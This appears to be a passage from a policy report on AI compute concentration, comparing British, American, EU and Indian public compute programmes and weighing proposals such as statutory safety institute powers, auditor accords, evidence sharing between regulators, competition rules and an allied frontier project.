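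Part 9 of the Enterprise Act generally makes it a crime to disclose what the CMA learns about a company, but it allows some sharing. The CMA may pass on information to help with its own work, so it could show a cloud company's documents to the institute's engineers and ask for advice. It may also pass on information to help certain other bodies carry out duties under listed laws, but Parliament has never given the institute any such duties. The institute's voluntary agreements with developers would probably limit what it could share with the CMA, and a developer that feared its test results might be used in a competition case could stop providing its models.

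## Publicly funded computing for AI research

Governments can also fund compute directly, and Britain, the United States, the European Union and India all have programmes that do this. The Indian government's press office, PIB, contrasts India's programme with the situation in countries where a few corporations own the AI infrastructure. The programmes have given hundreds of research groups and start-ups access to AI chips. But JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the European programme, has only about 1.4% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

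### Britain's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a small group of supercomputers for researchers, companies and public bodies. Its best-known machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) puts the cost of the first phase, which included the Dawn machine at Cambridge, at £300 million. The government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith at Cambridge in Dawn's place.

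Users receive time in GPU hours, each of which is one hour's use of one GPU (graphics processor), the usual kind of AI chip. The table combines the routes in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with the grants for government-backed start-ups in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The last column divides each grant by 5,444 chips.

| Route | Who can apply | Largest grant (GPU hours) | Same grant as time on all of Isambard-AI |
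| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | 10,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | 20,000 | 3.7 hours |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working on the government's science priorities, such as fusion or medical research | 1,400,000 | 10.7 days |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups in the government's £500 million fund | 1,000,000 | 7.7 days |

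UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, and the science department make the final decisions on applications. On a route for innovative companies, according to StartupMag, assessors sort applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and a partial lottery can decide among the middle tier until the hours run out. Researchers at University College London have used Isambard-AI to adapt one of Nvidia's open models to Welsh.

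The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. It also says that public machines will make up only a small share of the country's computing capacity.

### The US National AI Research Resource

Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the American programme, NAIRR, as a federation of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models. It has no central machine. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. By NSF's count, the programme has since included more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the partners, according to GovExec (2026).

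The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September the NSF made the programme permanent. It also gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with its counterpart in Texas, rather than to buy chips. The centre will train users, coordinate the partners and manage the portal through which American researchers and educators apply.

The NSF does not give a total number of chips for NAIRR, and one would be hard to calculate because the partners contribute time and credits on machines that they also use for other work. These contributions make the programme cheap for taxpayers, but its size depends partly on what companies choose to give.

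### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas". EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs the scheme. Start-ups and other small companies get free, customised support, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A European research consortium trained EuroLLM, a set of open models covering all the EU's official languages, on one of these supercomputers, in Barcelona.

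The gigafactories do not exist yet. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invited companies to build up to seven, in two sizes and two phases.

| Per gigafactory | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum size in phase one (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
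| EU money in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money in phase two, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion planned for the EU's seven AI gigafactories is committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Member states have to at least match the EU's contribution, and the Commission hopes for more than €20 billion from private investors. The EU's phase-two money depends on a budget that member states have yet to agree.

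The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time at the gigafactories once they are running, but will not own them. The EU's purchases at a site cannot exceed 17% of the cost of that site's computing equipment. Public authorities can give their share of the time to researchers, public bodies and companies, while the operator sells the rest. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to settle their budgets. The first sites are therefore unlikely to open before 2028.

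### The IndiaAI Mission

India's programme has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), and nearly half of it is for computing. Private companies own most of the chips. Firms such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the government pays part of each user's bill. The programme had 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The government has also ordered a smaller system for its own data centre in Delhi.

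A company training a model on good chips pays more than the official price of ₹65 an hour. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives the lowest bid for an H100 as about ₹140. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the normal subsidy at 40%, so the user pays about ₹84.

ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours by August. It had also chosen 20 proposals for new foundation models. The models already released include 30-billion- and 105-billion-parameter language models from the start-up Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI.

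The policy blog veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months. That alone is about 18 million GPU hours (4,096 × 24 × 182), so the official total probably leaves out the grants for foundation models. Reports also differ on how much of the computing bill these grants cover. Outlook Business's source says the government pays all of it, but Sarvam's reported subsidy was ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. In return, the state may get a 1–2% stake in the company.

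Many of the chips seem to be idle. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times reported that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the Mission had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. A senior official told Business Standard in October that India had too little demand and that the government would probably encourage the providers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates.

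The terms of access may partly explain why AI chips sit unused during a worldwide shortage. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who says that a seven-day limit on leases makes even fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) risky. A research executive adds that many of the GPUs suit inference better than frontier training. A start-up that needs the same 500 chips for three months may get little use from a large national pool.

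### Public and private fleets compared

Isambard-AI needs no conversion because its chips are H100s. Dividing by the 1,743,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI gives:

5,444 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31%

For India, the best starting point is the first bidding round, whose 18,693 GPUs included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak processing power, so it also counts as one H100-equivalent:

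12,896 + 1,480 = 14,376

14,376 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 0.0082, or 0.82%

This leaves out the AMD chips in that round and everything in later ones. If all 38,231 GPUs were as fast as an H100, India's pool would reach 2.2%.

Britain's target for 2030 takes more care. The government says AIRR will grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", where one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. At an H100's 16-bit speed, that looks like 420,000 chips. But Isambard-AI accounts for most of the 21 exaFLOPS, which works out at far more per chip:

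21 × 10^18 ÷ 5,444 ≈ 3.9 × 10^15

The government is evidently counting 8-bit operations, and also a feature that lets the chip skip zeros. Each of these doubles the rated speed. Scaling up from the number of chips avoids the problem:

5,444 × (420 ÷ 21) ≈ 109,000 H100-equivalents

| Public capacity | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's 2025 fleet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI | Running | 5,444 | 0.3 |
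| India's first-round H100s and H200s | Contracted, partly in use | 14,376 | 0.8 |
| JUPITER | Running | 24,000 | 1.4 |
| AIRR in 2030 | Planned | 109,000 | 6.3 |
| Seven gigafactories, phase one | Out to tender | 220,000 | 12.6 |
| Seven gigafactories, phase two | Depends on the next EU budget | 600,000 | 34.4 |

Private fleets are growing so quickly that the planned capacity will compare less well with them when it opens than it does in this table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Britain therefore expects to have roughly as much capacity in 2030 as OpenAI had in 2023, and all seven gigafactories together would open with less than OpenAI had in 2024.

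### What public compute is enough for

A common rule of thumb puts the compute needed to train a language model at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a small model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes around 58,000 GPU hours, slightly more than the smallest AI Open Access grant of 50,000. A university group can therefore train a useful model on a fairly ordinary grant. Safety researchers can train several versions to see which methods produce unwanted behaviour, or study how a model represents what it has learned.

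Testing a downloaded model takes even less computing time. A 10,000-hour Gateway grant would be enough to run Kimi K3 for around three weeks on the 18 or so H100s it needs. Marciniak argues that universities need enough capacity to check developers' claims without depending on the companies they are evaluating. Grants of this size can provide that capacity for open-weight models.

These public computing programmes are too small for frontier training. Even if Isambard-AI were used for nothing else, it would need about 530 days to do 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American rule. A Sovereign AI start-up with a million GPU hours can do about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of that. Sarvam's reported grant was much larger and could have covered 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put a single model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. India could not simply combine its whole pool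 for a bigger run, because the chips belong to 14 or 15 companies and are not in one cluster.

A large gigafactory built to full size could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. Apart perhaps from an expanded AIRR, it is the only one of these public investments that comes close to frontier scale, and the frontier will have advanced by the time it opens. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. These limits are one reason some people want allied governments and companies to build a joint frontier project instead.

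### What the safety institutes get

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest claim on public compute of any safety institute in these four programmes. The 2025 roadmap guarantees it a dedicated share of AIRR, as it does the Sovereign AI Unit, and lets it decide how to use that share. The institute therefore doesn't have to compete with universities for computing hours or explain a sensitive test to outside assessors. The roadmap lists evaluating models, attacking their safeguards and analysing frontier risks as intended uses, but doesn't give the size of the share.

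The guarantee is most useful for open-weight models, which the institute can run on its own share of the machine. It would not have helped during the dispute over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic controls the weights and the institute cannot run the model without them, however many public chips it has.

The guarantee also gives the institute no say over anyone else's computing hours. UKRI and the science department allocate time through the general routes, and the Sovereign AI Unit chooses its own companies. The institute is part of the same department, so its officials may well give advice informally. The NSF's announcement about NAIRR's permanent structure doesn't mention the American testing centre, and the centre rented commercial cloud servers for its tests of GLM-5.2.

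India has gone furthest in combining AI safety and computing in one programme. Its government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of "Safe and Trusted AI", one of the IndiaAI Mission's seven pillars. Subsidised computing is another pillar, and the same arm of the IT ministry administers both. In theory, this is the simplest way to connect a safety institute to the supply of chips.

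In practice, the institute doesn't seem to have any say over who gets them. Singh reports that allocation depends on the applicant's eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, with extra review for large requests. Safety is not among these criteria. One of Singh's interviewees, Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research and development arm, suggested giving safety researchers a basic allocation with very little paperwork, which implies that they don't already have one.

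According to veda.ng, Safe and Trusted AI gets about a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's 1% overhead line. That is roughly ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the Mission's total budget, while computing gets more than 200 times as much. The Mission already reviews large requests for compute, though, so it could ask India's AI safety institute to examine proposals for the biggest models at that stage. This would require an administrative decision rather than a new law.

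### Does public money strengthen the dominant suppliers?

Governments that want to reduce their dependence on a few companies usually have to start by buying from them. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia made at least 77% of the GPUs in India's first round. In July 2026, Britain added a call for cloud access to AIRR, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

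This complaint is weak as far as revenue is concerned, because Nvidia would lose little if these programmes disappeared. Isambard-AI's chips are about 0.03% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The first phase of all seven gigafactories combined would be only about 1%.

The effect on habits could last longer. Researchers who learn on Nvidia's software write code for it, which gives their later employers a reason to buy Nvidia chips. Free cloud credits can benefit a cloud company in the same way. Marciniak warns that reliance on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit their platforms and make results harder to reproduce. NAIRR is the most exposed of the four programmes to company influence because companies contribute some of its resources. A researcher who wants to publish an unflattering study of OpenAI's models might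 hesitate to rely on a programme that OpenAI supports, though there is no evidence that any partner has interfered.

The gigafactories carry a bigger risk, because the public guarantee could help build data centres that hyperscalers then rent. If member states match the EU's maximum exactly, public purchases would equal about a third of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the operator would have to find customers for the remaining capacity. The tender allows hyperscalers to be those customers and exempts their services from some of the rules on European control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) observes that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent much of the space in new European data centres. The think tank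 interface argues that the EU has concentrated on building capacity without asking who will use it.

### Bulk buying, open access and varied suppliers

Defenders of public compute reply that governments can choose what they buy and on what terms. The best evidence on price comes from India, where officials say competitive bidding produced hourly rates far below those available elsewhere, even for H100s. But the bidders were cloud companies, so the auctions put pressure on Indian companies with thin margins. Nothing suggests that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, charged them less for the chips.

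Those companies then had too few customers, so the government changed the terms. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as people apply. At the example prices an official gave Business Standard, this would cost about ₹2,500 crore if all the chips were Intel's Gaudi 2, and ₹7,400 crore if they were AMD's MI300X:

10,000 × 43,800 hours × ₹57 ≈ ₹2,500 crore

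10,000 × 43,800 hours × ₹168 ≈ ₹7,400 crore

The higher figure is about 70% of the Mission's entire budget. A long commitment makes it easier for a smaller cloud company to borrow money and compete with the hyperscalers. It also means taxpayers will pay for many idle chips if use stays near 22%.

India has had some success in broadening ownership. The chips belong to Indian companies, from large conglomerates to specialists such as E2E Networks, rather than to the five hyperscalers. The subsidy also helped Sarvam become a supplier itself. In November 2026 the company said it would host open-weight models for customers, including several Chinese models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* describes the resulting argument over whether a company with preferential access to GPUs should build a business on foreign models. A new company that hosts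 cheap models is good for competition wherever the models come from, but it is not what the government was paying for.

Public programmes can also buy from several chip designers. India's bidders offered chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. Britain's roadmap makes supplier diversity one of its buying principles and reserves part of AIRR for new kinds of chip. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommends that the gigafactories buy from several vendors and use open-source software that can run on a mixture of chips. Amazon's and Google's chips reduce dependence on Nvidia but increase dependence on two hyperscalers, so a long list of brands does not by itself show that supply is less concentrated.

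Technical standards may matter more than the first purchase. ADR Association's *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026) asks for documented interfaces between hardware and software, so that European chips arriving in 2028 or 2030 can fit into sites built around non-European ones. The tender partly addresses this. Bidders need a plan for European-controlled software within four years of a site becoming operational and should use open-source components as far as possible, but the tender only encourages them to use European chips.

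The tender also requires screening of every end user, including a hyperscaler's customers, and a dated plan for widening the customer base if a site starts with only a few large customers. These conditions would be more effective with a firm limit on how much of a site one company can rent. When EuroHPC JU chooses the winners in 2027, their lists of anchor customers will be the first real indication of whether public money is creating new competitors for Amazon, Microsoft and Google or more data centres for them to rent.

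## Proposed institutional designs

Public spending adds chips but does not change the powers of safety institutes or competition authorities. Other proposals would give an institute legal powers, bring in private auditors, require public bodies to share evidence, regulate the companies that supply compute, or combine competing developers into one joint project. Only some of these proposals would affect who owns chips, and the joint project would probably make concentration worse.

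### An institute with legal powers

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would require AI developers to share their test results with officials and to tell the government before building systems above a certain level of capability. Labour won the election that July but had not passed such a law by early 2026.

Under a law like this, developers could no longer refuse testing, at least for models they want to sell in Britain. A refusal would be a breach that the institute could take to court, and Parliament would learn of it. The law would not have settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

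Proposals in the United States go further, because several would let the government stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The House draft from June, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would ban state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

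Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. That department already runs the testing centre and the export-control bureau that took Fable 5 off the market. In June the bureau acted without much regard for the centre's tests, so a new law would need to connect the bureau's decisions to those tests.

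Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller plan on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
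- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access and check that its safety practices operate as described.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
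- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A well-defined procedure would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, Lifland's modelling suggests it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

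The rule's effect on competition depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If the rule applies to models stronger than every existing one, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals gain up to three months. That is a lot in an industry where the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind. If it applies to models stronger than their developer's previous one, every developer has to wait, and their ranking stays much the same.

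Amodei's plan adds two of the five levers, information and conditions on release. None of its principles concerns cloud contracts, mergers or who gets chips. The plan would not make it easier for a developer renting 20,000 chips to find another supplier, and a developer with only one model might not survive if the government blocked it.

Congress may be more receptive next year, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders want a bill. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could be unenthusiastic about one.

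### Private auditors under the White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

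The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| Commitment | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that keeps watch on model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
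| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (a goal, not a promise) | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. Six very large clients could make up most of this market, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a sizeable part of its income. Amodei's plan for government licences would help ensure that auditors are competent. It would do less to reduce their dependence on these clients, unless the licensing agency also assigned each company its auditor.

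The accord covers the users of compute better than its owners. Its signatories include all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 36% of the world's AI compute, did not sign, although Amazon and Microsoft attended the ceremony. An auditor at OpenAI checking the company's account of its training runs against its cloud suppliers' records would have no promise from those suppliers to rely on.

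Auditors could give governments information, but the published commitments don't say that officials will receive the audits. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, knows competition law and became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, but none of the five commitments deals with competition. The accord will probably leave compute concentration as it is, unless big customers start to demand the same audits from small developers that can't easily pay for them.

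### A duty to share evidence

A safety institute and a competition authority could each do more with the other's evidence, but British law gives them little reason or permission to share it. Some regulators are already required to consult other agencies. An American banking regulator reviewing a merger must normally ask the Justice Department to report within 30 days on how the merger would affect competition. In Britain, the 2024 digital markets law requires the Competition and Markets Authority to consult bodies such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner when its decisions may affect their work.

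The EU's Court of Justice created a similar duty in 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. It held that the German competition authority could consider whether Meta had broken data protection law, but had to consult the data protection authorities and could not contradict their decisions. Each authority keeps its own powers but must take the other's findings into account.

Applying these institutional models to AI is speculative, and in Britain it would require at least two changes to the law. First, Parliament would have to give the AI Security Institute statutory duties, so that the CMA could lawfully send it confidential documents relevant to those duties. Second, Parliament would have to specify when consultation is compulsory. A sensible trigger might be any merger case, conduct rule or decision to block an AI model that involves a frontier developer or one of its main cloud suppliers.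 The body consulted could have 20 working days to reply, and if the body making the final decision rejected the advice, it would have to publish its reasons.

The institute should not share everything it holds with the CMA, which doesn't need to know how to get past a model's safeguards. The institute could answer specific questions instead of handing over test results. For example, it could tell the CMA how close two models are in ability or how many chips a planned training run needs.

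This design would only give the CMA more information. It would lower concentration if the CMA used that information to stop a harmful deal or write a better rule. Otherwise, it would take up officials' time and have no other effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company with 35% of the British market for infrastructure services pays £2 billion for 15% of a frontier developer's shares and the right to send an observer to its board meetings. The cloud company will have 150,000 new H100-equivalents to rent out next year, and it promises 100,000 of them to the developer.

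The CMA could probably review this deal. It may look at stakes of 15% or more for signs of material influence, and the observer and the chip contract would count as evidence. The buyer's market share and turnover would meet the size test that took effect in January 2025. Ministers could also examine the deal under the National Security and Investment Act, which covers AI, but notification is compulsory only for stakes above 25%.

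The table shows what each body would learn and could do.

| Arrangement | What officials would learn | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute today | Whatever the developer chooses to tell it | Test the next model if the developer agrees |
| Institute with legal powers | The model's abilities and risks, and the size of the planned training run if the law covers compute | Insist on testing, and block the model if the law allows it, but not change the deal |
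| CMA alone | Voting rights, prices, the chip contract and the cloud company's capacity | Block the investment or attach conditions, if it finds influence and harm to competition |
| Both, with a duty to consult | How far the promised chips would put the developer ahead of its rivals | Write conditions that address the chips, with technical advice on their effects |

The arithmetic in the last row is simple, but it needs facts from both sides. Suppose the institute knows that competitive models will soon need 10^27 FLOP of training. At 40% utilisation, the favoured developer could finish such a run on its 100,000 chips in about 290 days:

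10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

A rival that rented all the remaining 50,000 chips would need about 580 days, and if two rivals split them, each would need more than three years. The chip contract would therefore do far more harm than the 15% stake, and limiting the developer's voting rights would not address that harm. The CMA could instead require the cloud company to offer half of the promised chips to all developers on the same terms.

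The harm from the contract depends on whether rivals can rent chips elsewhere. The CMA can ask other cloud companies for their spare capacity and waiting times. The institute can say whether the chips on offer suit a large training run, since 50,000 chips spread across ten sites are much less useful for one than 50,000 at a single site.

The two bodies might also disagree. The institute could find that the cloud company's new data centre protects model weights unusually well, and that sending developers elsewhere would make theft more likely. A duty to consult would make the CMA explain why more competition was worth the risk, though it wouldn't resolve the conflict.

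If the cloud company dropped the stake and kept the contract, it would probably escape merger review, and the institute's new powers wouldn't help. The CMA would have to designate the company and write a conduct rule.

### Competition policy for compute suppliers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats concentration in AI as a problem for competition policy. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025), CSET's Jack Corrigan warns that established technology companies can use their market power to tilt the industry in their favour. For compute, this approach means regulating the conduct, mergers and ownership of chip makers and cloud companies.

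A ban on long exclusive contracts would be the easiest rule to enforce, because officials can read the contract. A rule against cloud providers using a customer's data to compete with that customer would also be useful, and the EU already has one for Amazon and Microsoft. Rules on who gets scarce chips are harder to write well. If regulators told Nvidia to treat all its customers alike, and that meant selling to the highest bidder, the hyperscalers would win most of the auctions. Nvidia already has reasons to supply smaller cloud companies, because Google and Amazon design competing chips. A badly written rule could therefore leave those smaller companies with fewer chips than they have now.

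Separating businesses would have a more certain effect on ownership. In 1906 the US Congress banned railways from carrying most of the goods they produced themselves, to stop them from favouring their own coal over that of other mines. A similar rule for compute would make a company choose between renting out chips and building frontier models. Google would be the obvious target. If it had to split its quarter of the world's AI compute into two equal companies, the ownership index would fall by about 310 points:

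25² − (12.5² + 12.5²) = 625 − 312.5 = 312.5

That is a large change for an index somewhere between 1,150 and 1,600. But the split would break up the close work between Google's chip designers and model builders, which is one reason its chips can compete with Nvidia's. Weakening Google as a chip designer might strengthen Nvidia, whose market is far more concentrated.

Competition policy is the only one of the five designs whose main purpose is to reduce concentration. But it is slow, as the European and British cloud cases show, and a court could reverse a break-up years after the industry had changed. Rules on contracts would take effect sooner and do less damage if they proved mistaken.

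### An allied public-private project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for almost everyone. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. If the assumption is right, small developers can't compete at the frontier whatever regulators do, and the remaining options are projects run by big companies, by one government or by a group of allies.

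Belfield ranks these three options on seven properties.

| Properties | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The rankings are one author's judgments and do not include competition as a property. Including price, choice or the freedom to start a rival company would make the private option look better.

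The allied project would be a partnership between governments and companies. The United States would contribute chip design and cloud companies, and its allies would contribute ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories, skilled researchers and cheap energy. The project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. The American government would probably make the main decisions. Allies and companies could object and, as a last resort, withdraw their money and resources.

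Belfield says that a national project would be "a significant concentration of power" that could undermine democracy, and argues that in an allied project several governments would restrain one another. But an allied project would still put frontier training at one cluster and absorb the competing projects. It would control the supply of compute and, in effect, its ownership, and it would raise concentration more than any of the other four designs. Four or five frontier developers would become one, and a customer or government that disliked its terms would have no alternative.

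A government could centralise frontier AI development in one project without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the project took most of the available compute, other companies could not train frontier models. Lawyers dispute whether the president could go this far without Congress or the courts.

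Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised American AI project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject new training runs. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a protected channel would let them dissent anonymously through a representative. Teams would report to leadership at regular intervals, after each predefined increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The other features include internal auditors, separate risk monitors, research on verifying international agreements, limits on automated research, and a geopolitics division whose plans would cover an internal power grab.

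These features would make a single project safer, and the board in particular would restrain its leaders, but none of them would replace competitors. A hospital that thought the project charged too much, or a scientist who thought its models were poor, would have to rely on the board to act. Governments that chose this design would need rules on prices and access from the start, much as they have for electricity networks.

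The assumption behind a single allied project looks less secure than it did in 2024. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for it. Chinese developers have since stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute, which suggests that the project would still have rivals outside the alliance.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a regulated company was trying to write rules that would keep out its competitors. Sacks had earlier described the alarm about AI as a ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*) and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic".

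People outside the administration share this suspicion. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues from the left for regulation, but not for letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had accused his company of regulatory capture before.

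Estimating the cost of a rule is easier than proving motives. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $174 million, compared with an assumed $5 million per model for the developer's risk assessments, tests and evaluators.

| Threshold for the rules | Cost of the smallest run covered | Compliance cost as a share of it |
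| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU | $17 million | 29% |
| 10^26 FLOP, as in California | $174 million | 3% |

A developer that can afford enough chips to reach California's compute threshold can also afford to comply with the rules, but the same duties could discourage a newcomer at the EU's lower threshold. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*. A company that has to follow several sets of rules needs more lawyers, which is one reasonable argument for a single federal law.

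Amodei's plan also omits two protections that an incumbent would normally want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The high bar Anthropic proposes for the government to block a model is more convenient for the company, because the government could rarely use that power.

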